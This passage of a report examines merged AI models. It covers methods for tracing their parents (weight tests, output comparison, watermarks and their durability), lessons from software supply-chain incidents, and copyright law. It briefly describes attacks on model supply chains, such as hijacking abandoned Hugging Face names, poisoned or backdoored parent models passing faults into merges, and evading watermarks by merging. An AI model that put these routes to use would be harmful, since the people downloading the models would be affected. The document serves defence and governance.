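| Adapters of one size | 96% |
| Full fine-tunes | 94% |
| Adapters and full fine-tunes mixed | 83% |

For the mixed collection, the paper gives an accuracy of 90% in its text but 83% in its results table. In a deeper family of 121 models over five generations, accuracy was 79%. Random guessing would get about 5%.

The user has to say whether each model's training was broad or narrow, because the direction reverses between the two. The method gives every model except the root exactly one parent, so it could attach M to A, B or the base, but never to both A and B. It would still assign a parent if the real one were missing from the collection. Horwitz and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on merges and left the rest to future work.

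Merging can also bring a model closer to its base. *Stemma* measured one merge that was closer to the base than either parent was, because the parents' changes partly cancelled out. A method that assumed models farther from the base were newer would have wrongly dated the merge as older than its parents.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes mapping all public models, partly by inferring lineage from weights. Chen and colleagues counted 1.8 million models on Hugging Face, which form more than 1.6 trillion pairs, so a host would first need a way to rule out most pairs with little computation.

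### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' answers. The researchers send two models the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and count how often both choose the same next token. A fine-tuned model usually agrees with its parent more often than with other models.

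No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so the tester also measures how often the suspect model agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. The test reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with the best candidate more often than with any other model, by a statistically significant margin.

Using 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships in two collections totalling over 600 models of up to 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the parents it reported were correct. When the tester already suspected a particular parent, nearly all positive results were correct.

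In an open search, between 5% and 10% of positive results were wrong. The test's 5% significance level doesn't cover all of these errors because it accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two medical models trained on similar data may agree unusually often without being related. Using more prompts made this problem worse because the test began to detect real similarities unrelated to descent.

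Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, picked at random, 55% of positive results were correct in one collection and under 10% in the more varied one. The collections also contained many true descendants (383 of 531 models in the larger one). In a search through mostly unrelated models, a larger share of positive results would probably be wrong.

The method works poorly for merges because it returns at most one parent. If M agreed equally often with A and B, neither would beat the other and the test would report no parent. It also can't show which of two models came from the other, because M agrees with A as often as A agrees with M. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which models could be the parent.

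*Stemma* (2026), a paper unrelated to the prototype of the same name, describes a test for developers who suspect that another model was derived from one they control. The test requires next-token probabilities from the developer's model but only ordinary text from the suspect model. Like Nikolić and colleagues, the paper assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test.

### Marks planted before release

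B's developer could prepare for a dispute by planting a mark in B. One kind of mark, called a fingerprint, is a secret response to a secret prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe an example in which the developer trains the model on a random string and later checks whether a suspect model completes it.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in everything the model writes. In the common KGW scheme, a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Unwatermarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones on average, and 65 or more turn up by chance only about 1% of the time. Online services can add this pattern while the model generates text. With open weights the user controls generation, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights.

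*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such marks last in Llama 2 7B. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the detector found the mark, at a false-positive rate of 5%. KTH is another pattern in word choice, and GaussMark adds secret random noise to some of the weights. The merges combine the marked model with its unmarked original.

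| Change to the marked model | KGW | KTH | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99 | 77–78 | 95–97 |
| Merge, 30% unmarked | 82 | 18 | 82 |
| Merge, 50% unmarked | 50 | 15 | 68 |
| Merge, 70% unmarked | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55 | 12 | 66 |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 10 | 29 |

Quantization barely affects the marks, while merging and full fine-tuning weaken them badly. Each figure comes from 100 texts, so it could be off by up to about ten points.

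Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that none of the watermarks is durable enough. That's fair for identifying a single text found online, but someone who can question M can collect hundreds of texts. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector would flag about 5 out of 100 texts from an unmarked model. It flagged 50 out of 100 from the half-and-half KGW merge and 17 out of 100 from the weaker merge. Even 17 would be very unlikely by chance, provided the detector's error rate holds for the model in question.

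*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed to survive merging. At every training step, the method temporarily merges the watermarked model with the unmarked original in random proportions, then adjusts the watermarked model so that the merged model shows the watermark.

The researchers marked Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned it separately on maths and German, and merged the two resulting models in equal proportion using SLERP. The table shows detection at a stricter false-positive rate of 1%.

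| Language or subject of the text | Ordinary KGW mark | Merge-resistant mark |
|---|---|---|
| English | 34.8% | 47.0% |
| German | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| Maths | 8.3% | 53.0% |

The gains also held for plain averages and TIES. The new mark was no better at surviving fine-tuning, which cut detection from at least 96% to between 17% and 40% in the two fine-tunes. Marking the model also lowered its score on a set of school maths problems from 85.0% to 81.9%, about the same as with an ordinary mark.

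Both parents in that experiment came from the marked model. Such a mark would help the base's developer recognise M, but it wouldn't single out A or B. The closest comparison to a case where only B carries a mark is a merge of a marked model with its unmarked original. In a half-and-half merge of this kind using Qwen2.5 3B, the new training raised detection from 27.4% to 44.8%. With two other watermark schemes on Llama, detection rose from about 7% to 88% and from about 2% to 87%. Scharff and colleagues did not test DARE merges or chains of more than three merges.

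In principle, A and B could each carry a mark with its own key, and a tester could look for both in M. Neither study tried this. Both tested only watermarks, so their figures don't show how well a fingerprint survives.

If B's maker can prove when it planted a mark, the mark can show whether M derives from B or B from M. But it doesn't prove that M contains B's weights, because M could have picked up the mark by training on B's answers. Gloaguen and colleagues describe training a model on watermarked text as one way to give it the watermark.

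### Whether the evidence is good enough

The methods need different access and answer different questions.

| Method | Access needed | False positives | Several parents? | Direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Weights of M, the base and the candidates | None in four merges; no reliable rate | Yes | Usually, for merges |
| Independence test | Weights of both models | Rate set by the tester | Flags each relative separately | No |
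| Heritage recovery | Weights of the whole collection | No rate reported; up to 21% of links wrong | No | Yes, if the type of training is known |
| Answer comparison | Answers from the suspect, candidates and controls | 5–10% of positive results wrong | No | No |
| Watermark | Answers and the secret key | Rate set by the tester, 1% or 5% per text here | Possibly, with separate keys | Yes, with proof of date |

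A host already has the weights, and an uploader can challenge a mistaken label, so an independence test is good enough for a label such as "related to Llama 3.1". Automatically naming A and B as the parents would be premature, because the published test of *Stemma* covers only four merges and a mistake could attach B's licence to a model unrelated to B. The host could show the uploader the likely parents and ask for confirmation.

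In a licence dispute, B's maker has to show that M contains B and not a sibling of B. If M is a plain average, least squares can estimate its parents and their shares, and anyone can then repeat the merge. If the result's hash matches M's, B's presence is almost beyond doubt. If the modifier used an unknown random seed or trained the model further, the case depends on how well B explains M's changes compared with every plausible alternative, which an opposing expert could dispute more easily. Comparing the models' answers would be enough to justify asking for M's weights, but it shouldn't decide the case on its own.

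None of this settles whether anyone broke a licence. According to its page, *Stemma*'s results should not be treated as a finding of infringement and need human review. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that traces licence problems along declared links between models. The paper describes the tool's warnings as heuristic and the detection of undeclared links, such as distillation, as an open research question.

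A regulator opening an inquiry needs less certainty, especially if it can demand records and weights from the company. A positive result from an answer test aimed at one suspected parent is a reasonable basis for asking for them. A negative result is much less useful, because Nikolić and colleagues' test missed 10–20% of ordinary derivatives and would probably miss more if someone tried to hide a model's origin.

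Makers of harmful models have the strongest reason to hide where those models came from. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists tools for tracing such models among its priorities, and Casper and colleagues count provenance among the open technical problems. Until those tools improve, a regulator that finds no match should still ask the company for its build records.

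## What software dependency incidents teach about faulty parent models

If the medical team finds a serious fault in A, the hobbyist and the company need to hear about it, check whether M has the same fault, and get a repaired model. Software developers have often had to do the same with faulty packages. Their warnings, pinned versions and spare copies would mostly work for models too. Repairing a model is harder, because the hobbyist has to repeat the merge, and anyone who has trained M further will usually have to repeat that training.

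### Deleted packages and deleted parents

In March 2016 the developer Azer Koçulu deleted left-pad, an 11-line package that pads text to a given length, from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. He was protesting npm's decision to give the name of another of his packages to a company. Many large projects depended on left-pad, mostly through other packages, and their developers found out when their builds failed. Another developer published a replacement within about ten minutes, but many projects required the exact version that Koçulu had deleted. npm restored it from a backup about two and a half hours after the failures began.

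Deleting a parent model causes less immediate trouble than deleting left-pad did, because M keeps working without A. The loss matters only when somebody needs A again. But A would take far longer to recreate than left-pad, so keeping a spare copy is more important.

npm responded by restricting deletion, and authors can no longer freely remove a package that others depend on. The restriction has a cost. After attackers compromised the TanStack packages in 2026, it prevented their immediate removal, and the malicious versions stayed downloadable for hours, according to devtake. A model host that adopted npm's rule would need an exception for harmful files. It could, for instance, block ordinary downloads of a faulty model but keep a copy for people investigating its descendants.

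### Trusted names with new owners

In 2018 Dominic Tarr handed the npm package event-stream, which he had written but no longer used, to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The package had well over a million downloads a week. The new maintainer added a helper package and on 5 October published a malicious version of the helper, aimed at users of a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. Users learned of it on 20 November, after a developer looked into an odd warning message. npm removed the helper on 26 November. Copay's maker released a clean version and told users to move their money to new wallets.

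Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that a stranger could take over a trusted name on Hugging Face without the owner handing it over. After someone deletes an account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that fetch the model by name then get the new file.

Users would probably notice if the model vanished for a while, because their programs would report errors. But they see no errors if the owner moves the model to a new account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address until somebody registers the old name, and then the requests go to the newcomer's model.

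Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues still offered models from deleted accounts. On each platform they took over an abandoned name, uploaded their own model and got the platform to run it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. They told Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. When Saraf and Balassiano published in September 2025, they wrote that the wider risk remained.

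M's card names "roleplay-fan/model-B" without a version. If that account disappears and a stranger registers the name and uploads a model under it, anyone who tries to repair M by repeating the merge from the card will blend the stranger's weights into the new M. Recording B's commit hash would prevent this, because the stranger's upload would have a different hash.

### Flaws buried in other people's components

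Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. An engineer at Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in it, later named Log4Shell, to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. The flaw became public on 9 December. Apache's volunteers released a fix almost immediately, but needed several more releases that month to complete it.

Users took far longer. Many companies had Log4j only because another component included it, so they learned they were exposed from suppliers' notices or by searching their own systems. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. In July 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

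Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for similar hidden exposure to 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, mostly because their files could run hidden code when a program loaded or used them. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names, used Hugging Face's metadata to find the models' declared parents and children, and looked for the models in Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

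| Where flagged models turned up | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models named in at least one GitHub project | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| GitHub projects naming a flagged model | 5,040 |
| Software packages from projects that name one | 185 |
| Hugging Face Spaces using one | 1,239 |
| Flagged models with at least one declared child | 136 (0.8%) |
| Declared children of flagged models | 419 |
| Children that were flagged themselves | 43 |

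These counts measure possible exposure. A project can name a model without ever loading it, and the model named most often was a test file that Hugging Face made for automated checks. Scanners can also flag models wrongly. But the search missed programs that build a model's name as they run, and child models whose uploaders left the parent field blank.

About 10% of the declared children had flags of their own, compared with less than 1% of the two million or more models on Hugging Face. This suggests a model is more likely to contain risky files if its parent does. The true share among the children may well be higher, because scanning was incomplete. One flagged text classifier had 24 children, most of which nobody had scanned, and only four of the 24 had switched to a safer file format.

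Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs load flagged models. They found 554 places in Python code where the loading method was relevant to the model's type of flaw. In 553 of them, the program used no effective safeguard, either because the loading function had none or because the developer left it off. None of the recurring code patterns they found included a check of a model's hash or origin.

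The results apply only partly to merges. A merging tool reads the numbers in A and B and writes them to a new file, so hidden code in A's file normally wouldn't be copied, although it could still harm the hobbyist's computer. Behaviour that A learned from poisoned training data could pass into M, and Protect AI's scanner doesn't cover data poisoning. The scanner could therefore find nothing wrong with M even if M had the fault that matters most to the company.

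### Malicious releases from trusted projects

XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, depended for years on one unpaid maintainer. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning that maintainer's trust, gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published a version with a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on 29 March, nearly five weeks after the release.

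Most of the affected systems were test versions of Linux, whose makers went back to older releases of XZ within a day or so. The original maintainer published a cleaned-up release two months later. Many popular models also depend on one or two volunteers. Freund could trace the delay to particular code, but a tester who noticed something odd in B would find it harder to locate the cause because B's weights have no labels.

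Attackers needed much less patience in August 2026. They took over the account of the developer who maintains keyv, a storage package with about 620 million downloads in the previous month. At 09:35 UTC on 4 August, the project's release system published a malicious version that stole login credentials from the computers that installed it and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. By 13:20, there were 2,212 infected versions of 444 packages, according to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026).

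Outsiders raised the alarm quickly. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) dates the first reports on the project's page to 09:49, while Likhith puts the first public alarm at 10:17. npm began removing bad versions at 10:39. At 11:19 OSV, a public database, published *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), a warning that software can read automatically. By 18:10 npm had returned all 11 packages in the first wave to safe versions, but at least two later ones were still available.

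At first, nobody had a complete list of the affected packages. Snyk points out that early lists omitted one of the first 11. Two days later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) still put the total at "over 1,300" versions, well below Likhith's count.

Going back to an older version was easy, but anyone who had installed a bad one had to treat the computer as compromised and replace every password and key on it. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, quotes a security specialist who advised doing this even if the package had been installed but never used. The investigation can last much longer than the outage. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an internal inquiry that ended on 27 May and a separate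 audit by an outside firm.

The malicious keyv release also had a valid, signed build record, because the project's legitimate system had built it from source code that the attackers had changed. Someone who took over the medical team's account could publish a poisoned A with an equally valid record. Signatures would not have stopped the attack, but they help with the clean-up by showing exactly which releases came from the account while it was under way.

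### Abuse images in a training dataset

A parent model can also be faulty because of its training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images, included links to 1,008 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had trained Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators, on parts of the list. LAION, the nonprofit that created the list, took it offline that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed.

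Cleaning the list didn't change models that developers had already trained. The Stanford researchers recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. The main copy stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until the company Runway removed it in August 2024. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained, so it wasn't an ordinary recall. Another account soon hosted a copy.

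Hobbyists had by then fine-tuned and merged Stable Diffusion 1.5 into many other image generators. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could list all the generators derived from the dataset. Even with a complete list, repair would not have been easy, because the generators' makers would have needed a replacement base trained on clean data and then had to redo their own work on it.

### Recalling model A

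Suppose the medical team finds that some of A's training examples gave wrong drug doses. It corrects them, repeats the fine-tuning from the base, and publishes the result as A2. The hobbyist still has B and the recipe, so they can make a corrected merge, M2, the same way they made M.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (faulty) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A2 (corrected) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
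| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| M (average of A and B) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| M2 (average of A2 and B) | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

As with M, the merge itself is quick, and most of the work lies in testing the result.

The hobbyist could even manage without B. M is a plain average, so replacing A changes each weight by half the difference between A2 and A:

M2 = M + 0.5 × (A2 − A)

For weight 1, this gives 1.2 + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.4) = 1.1, as in the table. Anyone who has M, A, A2 and the coefficient can therefore make the repair, apart from small rounding differences, even if B's maker has deleted B. The company could do it if the hobbyist had lost interest. A TIES merge can't be repaired this way without B, because the change to each weight depends on both parents together.

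Suppose the company had fine-tuned M on 100 million tokens of its own customer chats and put the result, F, into its product. Replacing M with M2 would discard that training. Repeating it would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is 200 million times as many as the merge took, but only about three hours of work for one processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

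The data may be a bigger obstacle to retraining than the computing. If the company has deleted the chats for privacy reasons, it can't repeat the training. If it still has them, repeating the training won't give identical weights, so the new model will differ from F in ways beyond the correction, and the company will have to test it from scratch.

A shortcut is to add half of A2 − A directly to F, which keeps the company's training and takes very little compute to try. But the company trained on top of the faulty M, and that training may have reinforced the wrong doses or come to depend on other weights that the correction changes. The shortcut is worth testing as a stopgap, but if it fails, the company has to fine-tune M2 from scratch.

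A fault in the shared base would be much worse, because both fine-tuning teams would have to repeat their work on a new base before the hobbyist could merge their models. The company would have to wait for all of them. If B's maker had stopped working on it, a compatible version of B might never exist.

### Pins, mirrors and replacements

The software practice of pinning versions also works well for models. Hugging Face advises developers to pin a model to one commit, and Saraf and Balassiano give the same advice and show how to do it with a single extra setting. Nguyen and colleagues cite Hugging Face's advice, so they overstate the problem when they write that no mechanism ties a model's name to a verified hash. However, pinning is not automatic for models. Package managers record the exact version and hash of every component in a lockfile, while a developer who loads a model by name gets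 the latest files unless they specify another version.

A pin can also keep a bad version in place, so the company has to be able to change the pin quickly. Private mirrors have the same drawback. Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking important models and then copying them to storage the company controls. But Snyk warns that removing a version of keyv from npm doesn't remove the copies on private mirrors. A company that mirrors A has to delete its copy or block access to it when the medical team withdraws A.

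Replacement works less well for merged models than for software. Most keyv users could return to version 5.6.0, which they knew was clean, but M may never have had a clean version if A was faulty from the start. Comparing versions doesn't help much either. Snyk found that the malicious keyv differed from the previous release in only three files, while the differences between A and A2 would be impossible to review by eye.

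### Advisories for models

OSV's record for keyv is a good example of an advisory. It includes the package name, the affected version, the hash of the bad file, a link to the matching entry in another database, and instructions for users. Companies can use software to check such records against a lockfile or a bill of materials automatically. Advisory coverage is incomplete even for packages. In October 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported on eight malicious packages, some of which existing advisories had missed.

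Parts of such a system exist for models. Hugging Face shows scan results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and by April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories there. Google marks models with missing owners as unverified. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, catalogues failures in AI systems, including bias and unsafe behaviour. But Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent of package warnings for models, one that software could match to a particular model and pass down to its descendants.

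Software dependency incidents suggest putting warnings where developers download models. Many AI tools fetch files through the same few Hugging Face functions, so a revocation notice built into those functions could warn users of most of these tools, or ask them to approve the download. The notice would reach the hobbyist the next time they downloaded A. It wouldn't reach the company, which downloads only M, unless Hugging Face also attached it to every model that lists A as a parent.

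An advisory for A would need to include a test for the fault, which package advisories can usually omit. The company can't tell from M's list of parents whether M gives wrong doses, but it could find out in an afternoon if the medical team published a few hundred questions that A got wrong. For a backdoor, publishing the test could show attackers how to trigger it, so the medical team might have to share it privately with known users first. With a merged model, the team may never have heard of the people who most need that early warning.

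## Whether a merged model is a derivative work in copyright law

Free-software developers use copyleft licences to make people who build on their work share the result on the same terms. Suppose the medical team had released A under the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), instead of Apache 2.0. The hobbyist would have to publish M under the GPL only if M copies or adapts something in A that copyright protects. Calling M a derivative model in the technical sense doesn't establish that it does. In the United States it probably doesn't, because copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. If copyright does protect them, the argument that M is an adaptation of A and B is fairly strong.

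### How copyleft works

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and adapt a work, so everyone else needs permission. A copyleft licence gives that permission on the condition that anyone who passes on a work based on the original does so under the same licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that developers can enforce open-source conditions by suing for copyright infringement. Such a suit would fail against someone who never needed permission.

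The GPL relies on copyright law to determine which works it covers. Under version 3, a work is "based on" another if someone made it by copying from or adapting the other work "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". The licence exempts an "aggregate", which is a collection of separate and independent works on the same disk or in the same download that do not form a larger program.

Programmers have argued for decades about whether the GPL covers programs that link to a GPL library. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, holds that the program and library form one combined work, so the GPL applies to all of it. Others, such as the lawyer Lawrence Rosen, reply that a program can call a library's functions without copying or adapting its code. Courts have never clearly settled the question.

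The merged model M has no separate parts, so it can't be an aggregate, as a folder holding models A and B side by side would be. That removes the usual argument about linked libraries but raises the question of whether A contains anything protected by copyright. This question is harder because it is unsettled for A, while libraries are generally accepted to contain protected code.

### What counts as an adaptation

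The US Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one based on one or more existing works, such as a translation, film version, abridgment, or "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Courts read this more narrowly than it sounds, requiring the new work to be substantially similar to the original, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added, so the medical team could claim at most the changes it made to the base. The rest of A would belong to the base's developer.

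EU law gives copyright owners a broad right of reproduction, "in whole or in part", but no general right of adaptation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an 11-word extract can infringe if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Separate directives let the owners of computer programs and of creative databases control altered versions. UK law limits "adaptation" to listed kinds, such as an altered version of a program, and forbids copying any substantial part of a work. In both the EU and the UK, a claim over M would depend partly on whether A's weights count as a program, a database or something else.

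### Whether weights are protected at all

Copyright requires a human author, so the US Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court left that position in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning rules out copyright in most weights. A developer picks the data and the training method, but the training program sets the billions of numbers in the weights. The Copyright Office compares prompting a model to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way. They also argue that weights are functional, since weights mainly turn inputs into outputs. US copyright doesn't extend to a procedure, process or method of operation.

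One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is usually a translation of source code that a person wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

Photography offers a better argument for protection. A photographer doesn't place each speck of silver, but in 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) leaves open whether a trainer's choice of data, algorithms and parameters is enough for authorship. The argument is stronger for A than for the base model, because selecting a few thousand medical consultations involves more creative choices than collecting as much of the web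 as possible. But copyright in the selection of examples covers the weights only if the weights somehow contain that selection.

Developers have good reason not to argue that their models are compressed stores of works they own. Henderson and Lemley point out that doing so would repeat the argument that authors and publishers make against AI companies.

Nobody has properly tested any of this. Meta sent takedown requests over unofficial copies of its first Llama model in 2023, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent, and considers weights less likely than source code to qualify for copyright protection. The law may differ in other countries. UK law, unusually, gives the copyright in a computer-generated work with no human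 author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. In an Open Source Initiative forum thread, *Can a derivative of non-open-source AI be considered Open Source AI?*, one participant says that Japan recognises no copyright in weights, but a forum post is weak evidence of Japanese law.

The hobbyist has an even weaker claim to own M than the medical team has to own A, because the hobbyist only chose two parent models, a method and the number 0.5. Automated search reduces the human contribution further. In 2024, researchers at Sakana AI published an evolutionary method that tries many merge recipes and keeps those that score best. A person who uses such a method supplies the candidate models and the test, and the program chooses the recipe.

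That affects only the hobbyist's own rights in M. It doesn't weaken whatever rights the makers of A and B have, because a copy, such as a photocopy, can infringe even if making it took no creativity.

### The EU database right

The EU, unlike the US, also has a database right that requires no creativity. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Franceschelli and colleagues suggest that weights could qualify for this protection as a collection of independently retrievable numbers.

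The suggestion has two problems. First, the items in a database must be independent, which the Court of Justice takes to mean that each keeps its informative value when separated from the others. A program can look up weight 2 of A and find 1.0, but that number has no informative value on its own. Second, the court held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that only investment in collecting or checking existing data counts, not money spent on creating the data, and training arguably creates the weights.

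The database right also belongs only to makers established in the EU, so it wouldn't help the American and Chinese companies behind most of the well-known base models. Even if B's maker qualified, a court would have to decide whether averaging "extracts" numbers that it changes, so the right looks like a poor basis for copyleft.

### Whether M adapts A and B

If a court accepted that A and B are protected, a merged model would not need to contain exact copies of their weights to be a derivative work. A translation is a derivative work even if it shares no words with the original. In the three-weight example, a rule that required exact copying would cover the TIES merge more easily than the average, M, although both blend the same two models. The TIES merge has A's exact weight 1 and B's exact weight 2, while the only number M shares with either parent is weight 3, which is the same in both.

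The case for treating M as a derivative work is that every number in it comes from A and B by a fixed formula, whereas even a translator adds some judgement. Anyone with both parents and the recipe can confirm this by repeating the merge. M also benefits from the parents' training. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes how a merged model can inherit specialised abilities without the original training cost and without regard to licence terms. Franceschelli and colleagues, following earlier legal scholarship, treat a fine-tuned model as a derivative of its base, and it would be hard to accept that for A and reject it for M. A participant in the forum thread argues that if a very slight fine-tune made a model legally independent, anyone could escape any model licence with a few minutes of training.

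The first argument against treating M as a derivative work of A is that their similarity comes largely from the base. M's numbers are very close to A's, but so are those of the base and of every other fine-tune of it. Once a judge sets aside what came from the base, only half of the medical team's changes remain, and no reader could recognise anything in them. In the EU, the Court of Justice similarly held in *Pelham* (2019) that a musician who alters a sample until listeners can't recognise it has not reproduced the recording. The judge could compare the models' behaviour instead, but skill at answering medical questions is functional, and US courts exclude functional elements before comparing two programs. The cost of training doesn't support a claim either, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist* (1991) that effort alone earns no copyright.

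Most of these objections are objections to protecting weights at all. If a court had already decided that the medical team's pattern of changes was an original work, despite being unreadable and functional, it could hardly use those grounds to deny that M is a derivative work when M contains half of that pattern from the first layer to the last. An even merge of two protected parents would then probably count as an adaptation of both. The question is much harder for a parent with a 1% share, or one whose changes a method like TIES has mostly discarded. The forum argument carries less weight than it seems to, because Henderson and Lemley accept its conclusion and think many model licences are unenforceable.

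The hobbyist had to copy A to make M. If A's weights are protected by copyright, that copying would need permission even if M were not an adaptation. The GPL allows private copying and modification without conditions, so the copying wouldn't trigger copyleft, but a stricter licence could forbid it.

### Copies of training works inside the weights

Writers, songwriters and programmers whose work is in the training data may also have rights over M, whether or not weights are protected by copyright. If A's weights contain a copy of a song lyric, M may contain it too, and everyone who stores M may be storing the lyric.

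No model can contain all its training data. Franceschelli and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 70B was trained on about 230 times as many bits as its weights can hold. (The two totals they print are each a million times too large, but the ratio is right.) Figures in the Getty judgment imply a ratio of about 64,000 for the image generator Stable Diffusion. But models memorise some passages. When prompted with the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Llama 3 assigned "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue". It assigned each later word a probability above 0.9.

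The US Copyright Office concluded in a pre-publication report on generative AI training, released in May 2025, that model weights can infringe the reproduction or derivative-work right if the model has retained substantial protected expression from a work. In that case, anyone who later copies the weights, including the hobbyist, the host and the company, may also infringe, even if they took no part in the training. The report doesn't bind courts.

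Two European courts reached different results within a week of each other. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London considered whether Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its main claim because the training took place outside the UK. Its remaining claim was about importing and distributing the model, and Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty didn't claim the model stored its pictures. The judge held that an intangible article such as a model can be an infringing copy, but only if it has at some point contained a copy. The judge found that the model's weights never had, and the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes the finding that they are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

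One week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the model, whether one called this storing or learning. The EU's text and data mining exception didn't apply, because keeping whole lyrics goes beyond analysing them.

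The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence differed. Getty offered no evidence that the model had memorised any of its pictures, while GEMA, the German music-rights society, showed that a model had memorised lyrics. In the American case *Kadrey v. Meta* (June 2025), an expert using adversarial prompts couldn't get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The court didn't analyse whether weights are copies.

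Neither European ruling is final. In a follow-up judgment of 16 December, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge let Getty appeal, calling the issue a novel question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, a model might be an infringing copy even if it contains no pictures. Applying that to M would need a further argument, because the hobbyist only averaged two files and never handled a training image. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

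The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Conventus Law explains that the court no longer required an exact or complete copy, because what matters is which parts of a work the model retains, not how much. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany. This judgment can also be appealed, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026).

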